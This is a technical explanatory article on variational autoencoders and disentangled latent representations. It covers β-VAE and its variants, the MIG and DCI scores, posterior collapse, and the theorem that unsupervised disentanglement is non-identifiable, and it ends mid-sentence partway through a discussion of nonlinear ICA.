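# Variational autoencoder latent spaces as a source of continuous, disentangled concepts for explanation

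## Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and what is asked of their latent variables

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that compresses each item of data into a few numbers and rebuilds the item from them, under a penalty that keeps the distribution of those numbers close to a simple one. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as a way to fit probabilistic models to large datasets. Other researchers soon saw a second use for it. If each number smoothly followed one property of the data, such as an object's position or colour, people could describe a picture, or a classifier's decision about it, in terms of those properties without anyone labelling them first. By 2020 most of the leading methods for learning such numbers without labels were variants of the VAE, according to Locatello, Bauer and colleagues in *A Sober Look at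 the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020).

Researchers disagree about whether VAEs deliver this. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "continuous" and "disentangled" each cover several different properties.

### The plain autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into something of the same form as x. Each number in the code is a latent variable. Training adjusts both networks to make the output match the input, usually by lowering the squared difference between them. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, while its code might have ten. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that the code's small size prevents the networks from simply copying the input.

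A plain autoencoder is trained only to minimize reconstruction error, with no noise and no penalty on the code, so the loss puts almost no constraint on where the codes lie. The encoder could place all squares near 0 and all hearts near 1,000 without raising the loss, as long as the decoder could still reconstruct the images. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the usual worry that the codes can gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and that a code from an empty region decodes to meaningless output.

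### The variational autoencoder, step by step

A plain autoencoder's encoder maps each input to a single code, while a VAE's encoder maps it to a distribution over codes. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents this change as a merger of the autoencoder with older probabilistic models.

1. The encoder takes an input x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent variable. (In practice the network often outputs log σ, which keeps σ positive.)
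2. The computer draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every latent variable and forms the code z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction of x.
4. The computer works out the loss, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower it.

The form μ + σε keeps the randomness outside the networks, so gradients can pass back through μ and σ to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw of ε per input was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

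The Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is the posterior for that input. The prior is the distribution that the designer assumes for the latent variables before seeing any data, usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss for one input is

loss = reconstruction error + KL(posterior ‖ prior).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Some variants multiply this KL penalty by a weight β, which is 1 in the original VAE and above 1 in versions that aim at separate concepts. For a single latent variable, Kingma and Welling derived the penalty in closed form:

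½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.1 − 1 + 2.303), or about 1.20 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The distance between the mean and 0 contributes 0.50 nats, and the spread, which is narrower than the prior's, contributes 0.70. Widening the spread to σ² = 1 would remove those 0.70 nats, but the noise in the code the decoder receives would have a standard deviation more than three times as large. Training keeps the narrow spread only where this extra noise would raise the reconstruction error by more than the penalty would fall.

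A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every input incurs no penalty and carries no information, so the model no longer uses it. As σ approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit, so a VAE cannot map any input to a single exact point.

The loss comes from probability theory. The prior and the decoder together define a way to generate data, by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it. The probability of generating a given picture this way is an integral over every possible code, which is intractable for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling showed that the negative of the loss is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, so lowering the loss raises the bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the gap between the bound and the true value, which is the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the exact one. The derivation of the loss doesn't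 use meaningful properties or human concepts, so expecting the latent variables to line up with them requires a further argument.

A VAE is also closer to a plain autoencoder than this derivation suggests. Setting the noise to zero and dropping the penalty leaves a plain autoencoder. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) describe the VAE as a deterministic autoencoder with Gaussian noise added to the decoder's input. They consider this noise a key reason why the decoder's output varies smoothly. If so, simpler methods may provide some of the benefits that people credit to the probabilistic theory.

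### What "continuous" can mean

People who call a latent space continuous may have any of three properties in mind.

*Smooth decoding* means that a small change in the code produces a small change in the output. People rely on this when they move a slider for one latent variable and watch the picture change.

*Smooth encoding* means that a small change in the input produces a small change in the code. Where it fails, two nearly identical pictures can get quite different explanations.

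*Coverage* means that the codes between encoded points also decode sensibly. Interpolating between two pictures' codes to see what lies between them depends on coverage. Ghosh and colleagues define a smooth latent space as one where both encoding and decoding are smooth, whereas the clusters and gaps in *Mathematics of Data Science* are failures of coverage.

Ordinary network layers compute continuous functions, so a plain autoencoder's encoder and decoder are already continuous. Their steepness matters more, but it depends on the scale of the codes. If the encoder divides every code by 1,000 and the decoder first multiplies it by 1,000, the reconstructions stay the same, but the encoder becomes a thousand times less steep and the decoder a thousand times steeper. A plain autoencoder has no preferred scale, so comparing its steepness with a VAE's means little unless scale is taken into account.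 In a VAE, the KL penalty sets a scale. Shrinking both the code in the earlier example and its noise by a factor of 1,000 would raise the penalty on that latent variable from 1.20 to about 7.56 nats.

Coverage depends on where the codes of the whole dataset lie. The aggregated posterior is the average of the posteriors over all the data. The penalty compares each input's posterior with the prior separately, which does not guarantee that the aggregated posterior matches the prior. Ghosh and colleagues report that it rarely does. A latent hole is a region that is likely under the prior but where the encoder puts few or no data points, so the decoder has had little or no training there.

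Smoothness can also conflict with the goal of having one latent variable per property. Rotation is the standard example. In *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) pointed out that an object that keeps turning returns to where it started, but a code never does if the same step is added each time. A single latent variable for rotation must therefore jump somewhere. A heart turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as an upright one, but if the variable runs from 0 to 360, their codes are at opposite ends of it. Using two latent variables, the sine and cosine of the angle, would remove the jump, but rotation would then be split across two variables.

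### Disentangled, identifiable, and why an explanation needs both

Someone drawing a white heart on a black background chooses its position, size and rotation. These are factors, the properties that varied when the data was generated. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own latent variable, so that moving the heart to the right changes one latent variable and enlarging it changes a different one. Locatello and colleagues give this as the common intuition and add that no formal definition is widely accepted. Reed and colleagues use a looser version in which each factor has a group of coordinates, which would allow an angle to be represented by its sine and cosine.

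For an entangled code, write h for the heart's horizontal position and s for its size, both on a scale centred at 0, and let the two latent variables be

a = (h + s)/√2 and b = (h − s)/√2.

A decoder can recover h = (a + b)/√2 and s = (a − b)/√2 and rebuild the picture perfectly. But moving or resizing the heart changes both latent variables.

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. This property is separate from disentanglement. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random starting weights and reach equal losses, but one ends with h and s as its latent variables and the other with a and b. The latent variables are then not identifiable, even though the first run happened to produce a disentangled code. Latent variables can also be identifiable without being disentangled,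 since a training rule might arrive at a and b every time.

Here, a concept is a learned variable or direction offered to a person as a meaningful unit of explanation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead use the word for the true factors. Keeping the two apart is useful because the open question is whether the learned concepts match the factors.

Suppose a classifier outputs "large" whenever s is above 0, and a heart has h = 0 and s = −0.5. To find out what the classifier responds to, an analyst raises a by 1 and leaves b alone. The heart moves right and grows, as h and s each rise by about 0.71. Since s is now 0.21, the output flips to "large". If the analyst had earlier labelled a as "position", they would attribute the decision to position, which has no effect on this classifier. With a disentangled code, the analyst could have changed size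 alone.

Identifiability matters because, without it, a second run of the same method can return different concepts that fit the data equally well. The explanation can then attribute the decision to a different property even though the classifier has not changed. An analyst without labels for the factors could not tell which run to believe.

### Datasets with known factors

To check whether latent variables match factors, researchers need data whose factors they know, so they mostly use synthetic pictures. In *dSprites* (2017), Matthey, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 black-and-white pictures of a shape, one for each combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018) released as the *3D Shapes Dataset*, has 480,000 colour pictures of an object in a room. Its factors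 are floor colour, wall colour and object colour (10 values each), size (8), shape (4) and viewing angle (15). Cars3D, which is based on the car renderings of Reed and colleagues, has about 17,500 pictures of 183 car types, seen from 4 camera heights and 24 angles around the car.

Such data suit the method because every combination of factors appears once, which makes the factors statistically independent. In street photographs, by contrast, a car's size in the picture and its position are usually correlated. Some factors are still awkward. The 183 car types have no natural order, yet a disentangled code has to represent them with a single number. In dSprites, a latent variable for shape that runs from square to heart passes through codes for shapes that appear in no training picture, so coverage may not have a clear meaning there.

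### Two scores

The *mutual information gap* comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. The mutual information I(z; v) between a latent variable z and a factor v is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. For each factor, one finds the latent variable with the most information about it and the runner-up, takes the difference, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v), which is the total uncertainty there was to remove. The score is the average over all K factors:

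MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_next; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

The score lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a code has two latent variables and the factors are horizontal position and size. Position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If latent variable 1 supplies 4.5 bits about position and latent variable 2 supplies 0.5, the gap for position is (4.5 − 0.5)/5 = 0.8. If latent variable 2 supplies 90% of the entropy of size and latent variable 1 supplies 10%, the gap for size is also 0.8, and so is the score. In the code made of a and b, where h and s have the same distribution, symmetric about 0, both latent variables have the same information about position and the same about size. Both gaps and the score are therefore 0, although the code has lost no information.

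*DCI disentanglement* asks how many factors each latent variable helps to predict. It is the D in a framework by Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams from 2018, whose other parts are completeness (whether a factor sits in one latent variable) and informativeness (whether a predictor can recover the factor from the code at all). One trains a predictor for each factor with the latent variables as its inputs, and reads off the importance Rᵢₖ of latent variable i for factor k, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing Rᵢₖ by the total for latent variable i gives shares Pᵢₖ. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, write the score as

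Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log Pᵢₖ, with logarithms to base K, and D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ,

where the weight ρᵢ is latent variable i's part of all the importance. A latent variable that helps with a single factor gets Dᵢ = 1, and one that helps equally with all of them gets 0. Suppose that latent variable 1 has importance 0.9 for position and 0.1 for size, and latent variable 2 the reverse. The entropy of the shares (0.9, 0.1) is 0.47, so each latent variable scores 0.53, and so does the code as a whole. Importance and information are different quantities, but it is still worth noticing that a 90-to-10 split comes out as 0.8 on one score and 0.53 on the other.

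The scores also treat duplicate latent variables differently. If a code separates position and size perfectly, and a third latent variable is added that exactly copies the one for position, DCI disentanglement stays at 1 because each latent variable still encodes only one factor. The mutual information gap for position falls to 0 because two latent variables are now equally informative about it, and this lowers the overall score to 0.5. Chen and colleagues intended their measure to penalize both rotated and redundant codes.

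The formulas for both scores leave some choices open. Locatello and colleagues use the encoder's mean μ as the code, whereas Chen and colleagues used the sampled z. For the mutual information gap, Locatello and colleagues sort the values of each latent variable into 20 bins over 10,000 pictures, and for DCI they fit gradient-boosted decision trees. Eastwood and colleagues scored artificial codes on Cars3D and on MPI3D, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm. True factors with a little noise added scored between 0.93 and 1.0 on D, depending on the dataset and the predictor. Evenly mixed factors should have a D of 0 in theory but scored between 0.08 and 0.21, so a trained model with a D of 0.2 may have separated nothing.

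Perfect scores are connected to identifiability. Eastwood and colleagues proved that if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, the code has as many latent variables as there are factors, and the importance measure is suitable, then each latent variable is an invertible function of exactly one factor. This test requires a trained code and labels for the factors, and it leaves open whether training without labels would reach such a code again. The scores also measure association, and real codes fall short of perfect scores. When Mueller and colleagues applied DCI to features inside language models, they found high disentanglement, yet changing one feature often altered several properties of the text.

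## The case that the VAE's penalty separates concepts

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) at Google DeepMind proposed in *β-VAE* that a heavier KL penalty would separate the factors in a dataset without labels. They multiplied the penalty by a weight β above 1 and left the rest of the VAE unchanged. They derived this change from the problem of minimizing the reconstruction error while keeping the KL penalty below a fixed limit. The weight sets the trade-off between the two, so with β = 4, adding a nat to the KL penalty reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 4 nats.

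They expected the tight limit on information to make the model "learn the most efficient representation of the data". If independent factors generated the pictures, a code that gives each factor its own latent variable avoids encoding the same information twice. The prior also favours this arrangement, because its latent variables are independent.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that independence alone would not be enough. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, also produces uncorrelated variables, but these generally do not match the factors. A follow-up paper from the same group tried to identify what else is needed to align the latent variables with the factors.

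### Why a noisy channel might favour separate factors

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent variable as a noisy channel from encoder to decoder. The channel carries more information if the means for different pictures lie further apart or if the noise shrinks, and both changes raise the KL penalty. A heavy penalty therefore makes the posteriors of different pictures overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that more probably came from another picture. This mix-up adds the least reconstruction error when the two pictures look alike, so placing similar pictures next to each other in the latent space minimizes the loss.

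In an experiment on pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in position, a plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent variables, and at some points a small change in the code made the dot jump. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 150, the model used two latent variables and the dot moved smoothly.

Rotating the whole latent code keeps similar pictures close together, so closeness alone does not determine which way the axes point. Burgess and colleagues explain the direction of the axes by the factors' "different contributions" to the reconstruction. Drawing a heart a few pixels from its true position increases the reconstruction error more than getting its size slightly wrong, so position should be encoded with less noise than size. The encoder can set noise levels only for individual latent variables, so it has to put position and size in different variables to give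 them different precision.

The earlier example of a heart with position h and size s shows how separating concepts can lower the penalty. Suppose a good reconstruction needs noise of standard deviation 0.1 or less in h but tolerates 0.5 in s. A code with h and s as its latent variables can use those two noise levels. In the mixed code, where a and b each combine h and s in equal parts, any noise in a or b affects h and s equally. The way to keep h precise with the smallest penalty is to set both noise levels to 0.1. By the formula for the KL penalty, this adds about 1.49 nats per picture, and the code then represents size with a precision that the decoder barely uses.

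On this argument alone, diagonal axes would have the same penalty as aligned ones when two factors need equal precision, as horizontal and vertical position do. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found latent variables aligned with the horizontal and the vertical, and wrote that such alignment was not guaranteed but very common in practice. A rival explanation for this alignment is based on the decoder's geometry.

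Burgess and colleagues also measured which factors are worth encoding first. They gave a model the true dSprites factors, added noise to each at a learned level, and trained a decoder to draw the picture. During training they raised the permitted KL penalty from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model used only the two position factors, in equal shares. Size entered at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the rotation by 23.8. Since this model received the factors already separated, the experiment supports the claim that some factors are worth encoding before others but does not test whether a VAE would separate them.

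The result suggested a training method, capacity annealing, which uses an ordinary encoder and the loss

reconstruction error + γ|KL − C|.

The target C starts at 0 and rises slowly, so that the model can learn to encode each factor in a latent variable before the next becomes worth encoding. On dSprites, Burgess and colleagues set γ to 1,000 and raised C to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps.

### The three parts of the penalty

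In the same year, Chen and colleagues gave a more precise account of what β multiplies. Write q(z|x) for the posterior of picture x, q(z) for the aggregated posterior, q(zⱼ) for the distribution of latent variable j alone under q(z), and p(z) for the prior. The KL penalty, averaged over the dataset, is

E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)],

where E is the average over pictures and over codes drawn from their posteriors. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and log ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) leaves the total unchanged. Since the prior's latent variables are independent, p(z) is also a product, and the terms regroup as

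E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ E[log q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

The first term is the mutual information I(x; z), which is how much information a code contains about the picture it came from. The middle term is the *total correlation*, which measures how far the latent variables are from being independent. It is 0 if they are independent, and for two Gaussian latent variables with a correlation of 0.9 it is −½ ln(1 − 0.81), or 0.83 nats. The last term is the sum, over the latent variables, of how far each one's own distribution is from the prior. None of the three terms can be negative, so the average KL penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information.

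Raising β therefore penalizes both dependence between the latent variables and the information they carry about the picture. Chen and colleagues attribute β-VAE's success to the total correlation term, and Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attribute its poor reconstructions to the mutual information term. Both groups conclude that the extra weight should go on total correlation alone.

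Another reason to single out total correlation is that β-VAE's equal weighting can fail to favour the separated code. Let h and s be independent and uniformly distributed with variance 1, and ignore the encoder's noise. Their total correlation is 0, while that of a and b is 0.307 nats. But a and b each have a distribution closer to a Gaussian, which lowers the total mismatch with the prior from 0.353 nats to 0.046. The two parts add up to 0.353 nats for either code. β-VAE weights them equally, so in this example they add the same penalty for both codes. Extra weight on total correlation alone would make the penalty lower for the separated code.

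### Four ways to change the weights

Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) is an average over the posteriors of the entire dataset. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE estimates it with a second network, called the discriminator. The method shuffles the values of each latent variable separately across a batch of pictures, which removes any dependence between the variables. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it assigns to a code being real, the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes estimates the total correlation, and the VAE trains to lower this estimate. The discriminator's estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

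Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE estimates q(z) without a second network, using the posteriors of the images in the current batch, weighted to account for the size of the dataset. The two methods have the same loss apart from how they estimate total correlation.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a simpler target with their DIP-VAE, which penalizes covariances between latent variables and pulls each variance towards 1. Version I applies this to the encoder's means and version II to the sampled codes. But covariance detects only linear dependence. In the example above, a and b are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the penalty on the mixed code is zero.

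| Method | Change to the VAE loss | Part of the KL penalty affected |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | adds (β − 1) × KL penalty | all three |
| Capacity annealing | replaces the KL penalty with γ × its distance from a rising target C | the sum of all three |
| FactorVAE | adds γ × total correlation | total correlation |
| β-TCVAE | adds (β − 1) × total correlation | total correlation |
| DIP-VAE | adds squared covariances and squared deviations of variances from 1 | total correlation and mismatch with the prior, through variances and covariances only |

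Researchers still use these losses as components of new ones. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines β, a capacity target and a separate weight on total correlation in a single loss.

### What the original papers found

The results of 2017 and 2018 looked strong, though later and larger tests were less favourable. Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE along with their own score for disentanglement. They fix one factor, draw pairs of pictures that share its value but differ in the others, and average the absolute differences between the two codes in each pair. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the fixed factor from these averages. On the 2D shapes later released as dSprites, β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, PCA 84.9% and the plain VAE 61.58%.

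There are two reasons to discount the gap between 61.58% and 99.23%. First, Kim and Mnih showed that the classifier can reach 100% even when one factor is missing from the code, because it can identify that factor by elimination. Their β-VAE ignored rotation but still got a perfect score when they left shape out of the test. Second, scores varied between research groups. Kumar and colleagues used the same network architecture and number of latent variables, but their plain VAE scored 81.3% and their β-VAE with β = 4 scored 80.7%. They had to raise β to 60 to reach 95.7%.

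Much of the early enthusiasm came from latent traversals, in which a researcher changes one latent variable in steps, holds the others fixed and looks at the decoded pictures. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues found that β-VAE had separate latent variables for head angle, expression and hair style. In the plain VAE, the variable that turned the head also changed the expression and apparent gender. On rendered chairs, β-VAE separated viewing angle, width and leg style, and it produced an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination not in the training data. On the 2D shapes, it had one latent variable for each position coordinate, one for size, and two for rotation that resembled a sine and a cosine.

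Burgess and colleagues reported traversals but no scores for capacity annealing. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate latent variables changed position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Traversals like these show what one trained model can do but, as Kim and Mnih point out, give little evidence of how often training produces such a model.

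Kim and Mnih trained each setting with ten random seeds on dSprites and used a stricter score, based on which latent variable varies least when one factor is fixed. At about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE averaged 0.82 and β-VAE 0.73. Neither method reliably captured shape. On Shapes3D, the best runs of both methods scored a perfect 1.00, but across seeds both had trouble separating shape from size.

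Chen and colleagues compared methods on dSprites and synthetic faces, scoring disentanglement by mutual information gap. β-TCVAE had the highest median score. Over 40 random initializations for each setting, its average score rose as total correlation fell, and the link was weaker for β-VAE. This is the best early evidence that independence between latent variables matters. The results also suggest that the method is unreliable, since about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly. Disentangled models became even less likely when they sampled the face data so that some combinations of angles were more common than others.

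How DIP-VAE compared with β-VAE depended on the disentanglement score. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-I scored higher than β-VAE with β = 60 on Higgins and colleagues' score, 98.7% to 95.7%. Kumar and colleagues proposed another score, which predicts each factor from one latent variable at a time and takes the gap between the best predictor and the second best. DIP-VAE-I did worse on that score, 0.19 to 0.55, and its traversals also looked less separated.

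### The price: blur and posterior collapse

In the same comparison, the reconstruction error per pixel rose from 0.0017 for the plain VAE to 0.0113 at β = 60, and Kumar and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as hazy blobs. Blur is expected when the code carries too little information. If the code leaves the exact position of a heart uncertain, the decoder minimizes expected squared error by drawing the average of all the hearts it might be. Higgins and colleagues also found that disentanglement rises with β and then falls, because a code with too little capacity has to represent several factors together.

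This trade-off is not visible in the total loss alone. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) presents models with the same total loss but different reconstructions, and recommends reporting the reconstruction error and the KL penalty separately.

In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for a latent variable whatever the picture, so the variable carries no information. Some collapse is useful, because a VAE with ten latent variables and five factors ought to leave a few variables unused. Kumar and colleagues found that DIP-VAE-I, which keeps all of them active, could split one factor across several. Collapse also makes total correlation a misleading target on its own, since Kim and Mnih note that total correlation is 0 when all but one of the latent variables have collapsed.

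The loss itself determines what disappears. Take one direction in which the pictures vary, with variance λ, and let η² be the noise variance that the decoder assumes, so that the squared error enters the loss divided by 2η². Sending R nats about this direction can at best reduce the remaining variance to λe^(−2R). This direction then contributes

λe^(−2R)/(2η²) + βR

to the loss. Starting from R = 0, a little information lowers the first term at a rate of λ/η² and raises the second at a rate of β. If λ is at most βη², sending anything at all makes the loss worse, and the latent variable collapses. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same threshold for VAEs whose encoder and decoder are linear.

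Small details are lost first because λ depends on how many pixels change and how often. Suppose a mark turns 10 pixels from black to white in half of the pictures, independently of everything else. Its variance is λ = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. With η² = 1, a common default, the model keeps the mark at β = 1 and loses it at β = 4. If the mark appears in only one picture in a hundred, λ is about 0.1 and even the plain VAE (β = 1) loses it. A property that changes 400 pixels in half of the pictures has λ = 100, so the model keeps it at either setting.

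This calculation does not depend on how a classifier uses the pictures. A heavily penalized VAE has no latent variable for the 10-pixel mark, so if a classifier's decision rests on that mark, an analyst could change every latent variable without finding the reason for the decision. This matters in medicine. *Representation learning from OCT images* (2026), a review of models for retinal scans, calls fine structural details essential for diagnosis. Even in dSprites, a classifier that separates hearts from squares uses shape, which becomes worth encoding only after position and size.

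Experiments with non-linear networks broadly agree with the threshold. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on handwritten digits. They counted a variable as collapsed if its KL penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the pictures. The share that collapsed was 90% with η² fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. On CelebA the pattern was less regular, with 3% collapsed at η² = 1 and 33% at 0.1. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted that every latent variable collapses once η² exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. In artificial data where that variance was 1, the KL penalty did reach zero at η² = 1.

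The KL penalty is not the only cause of collapse. Lucas and colleagues proved that in linear models with η² fixed too high, the same collapsed solutions appear even when the model maximizes the exact probability of the data instead of the VAE's approximation. Letting the model learn η² helped only partly. On the digits, runs that started from η² = 10 ended with 74% of latent variables collapsed, against 27% for runs that started from 0.001, although both ended at similar values of η². *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) traces part of the problem to bad local minima that also occur in ordinary deep autoencoders.

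A common remedy for collapse is to raise the weight on the KL penalty gradually from 0 to 1, but Lucas and colleagues found that latent variables typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1. Researchers are still proposing new remedies, including *λ-VAE* (2026). Lowering β or η² preserves small details, but it also loosens the limit on information that was supposed to make separate factors the most efficient code.

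## The case that data alone cannot fix the concepts

FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE all push the latent variables towards independence so that they will ideally match the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets of variables are equally independent and account for the pictures equally well, but mix all the factors together.

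### The theorem

Let z be a list of d latent variables, with d at least 2, whose joint density is a product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which means that the variables are independent. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every output of f depends on every input. That is, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for all i and j, except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero.

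The transformed variables f(z) match the prior as well as the original factors z do, but changing a single factor in z changes every variable in f(z). Locatello and colleagues call this complete entanglement.

### Building such a map

The simplest case is two independent standard Gaussians, the usual prior of a VAE. Their joint density is e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

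f(z₁, z₂) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2).

The point (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71). Both points are at distance 1 from the origin and have density 0.097. Every other point also keeps its density when it moves, so the distribution stays the same. But raising z₁ by 1 raises both new variables by 0.71. If z₁ is the heart's position and z₂ its size, the new variables are b and a from the earlier example.

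For most other distributions, rotation alone does not keep the variables independent. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, their points fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. Near a corner of the diamond, the value of one rotated variable confines the other to a narrow range, so the two are no longer independent. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by turning the uniform variables into Gaussians first. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the Gaussian quantile function.

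1. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each variable separately. This gives two independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees. The results are still independent standard Gaussians.
3. Apply Φ to each variable separately. This gives two independent uniform variables again.

The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.76, 0.76). Lowering only the first input from 0.84 to 0.16 changes the result to (0.24, 0.24), so both outputs depend on the first input.

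For other independent variables, the method needs one more step at each end. The function F first turns each variable into a uniform one by replacing each value with the probability of falling below it, and F⁻¹ reverses this at the end. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write the whole chain as one formula, which applies from right to left:

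F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F.

Here R is the rotation. In two dimensions, any angle works except multiples of 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many maps. In higher dimensions, R can be any rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. For three Gaussians, one such matrix replaces z₁ with (z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃)/3 and transforms z₂ and z₃ in the same way.

The total correlation penalty also cannot distinguish the separated code from the mixed code under these maps, although it was lower for the separated code in the earlier example with uniform h and s. If the mixing goes through the Gaussian quantile function instead of a plain rotation, both codes have a total correlation of 0. Any other penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of the codes is also equal for both.

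### Why more data does not help

A decoder g turns a code z, sampled from the prior, into a picture g(z). A second decoder can apply f⁻¹ to its own code and then apply g to the result. Since f leaves the prior unchanged, so does f⁻¹, and the two decoders produce every picture equally often. In the hearts example, the two inputs to g are position and size. The second decoder rotates its two inputs back into a position and a size, then draws the same heart as g.

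Suppose an artist makes one collection of hearts by choosing each heart's position and size, and another by turning two dials that each change both. If the settings follow the distributions above, the collections contain the same pictures in the same proportions. A method that uses only the pictures has to treat the collections alike, so if its latent variables match position and size, they are disentangled for the first collection and entangled for the second. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that this remains true with infinite data.

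Probably nobody would design dials like that, but this is an assumption about where the pictures came from, and we cannot confirm it from the pictures alone.

### The older result in independent component analysis

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not surprise specialists in independent component analysis (ICA). ICA is a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices at a party from several microphone recordings. In linear ICA, the data are x = As, where s is the list of sources and A is an unknown matrix.

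Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists the harmless ambiguities that no linear method can remove: the order of the sources, their scale and sign, and a constant shift. Up to these ambiguities, the sources are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit this theorem to Pierre Comon's 1994 work, though it builds on results by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich from the 1950s.

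Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities, which is simplest to follow with two sources. Rescaling the data so that the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1 leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Suppose that rotating the independent sources s₁ and s₂ by an angle θ gives variables x₁ and x₂ that are also independent. Then the log density of the data is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and differentiating it once by each variable must give 0. Written in terms of the sources, that derivative is

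sin θ cos θ [L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)],

where L₁ and L₂ are the log densities of the two sources. One way for this to be 0 is that θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which merely swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be 0 for every pair of values, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Only Gaussians have log densities with a constant second derivative. If even one source is not Gaussian, a rotation that mixes the sources therefore makes them dependent, and this dependence shows up in the data.

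The standard VAE prior is Gaussian, which is the exceptional case. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the problem by counting unknowns. With ten Gaussian sources and ten observed variables, the covariances give 55 distinct numbers, but the matrix A has 100 entries. The remaining 45 unknowns are the angles that specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

A non-Gaussian prior solves the problem if the decoder is linear, but VAE decoders are neural networks. Once the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, the shape of the sources' distributions no longer helps. Darmois published a construction in 1952 that demonstrates this. For two observed variables, it defines

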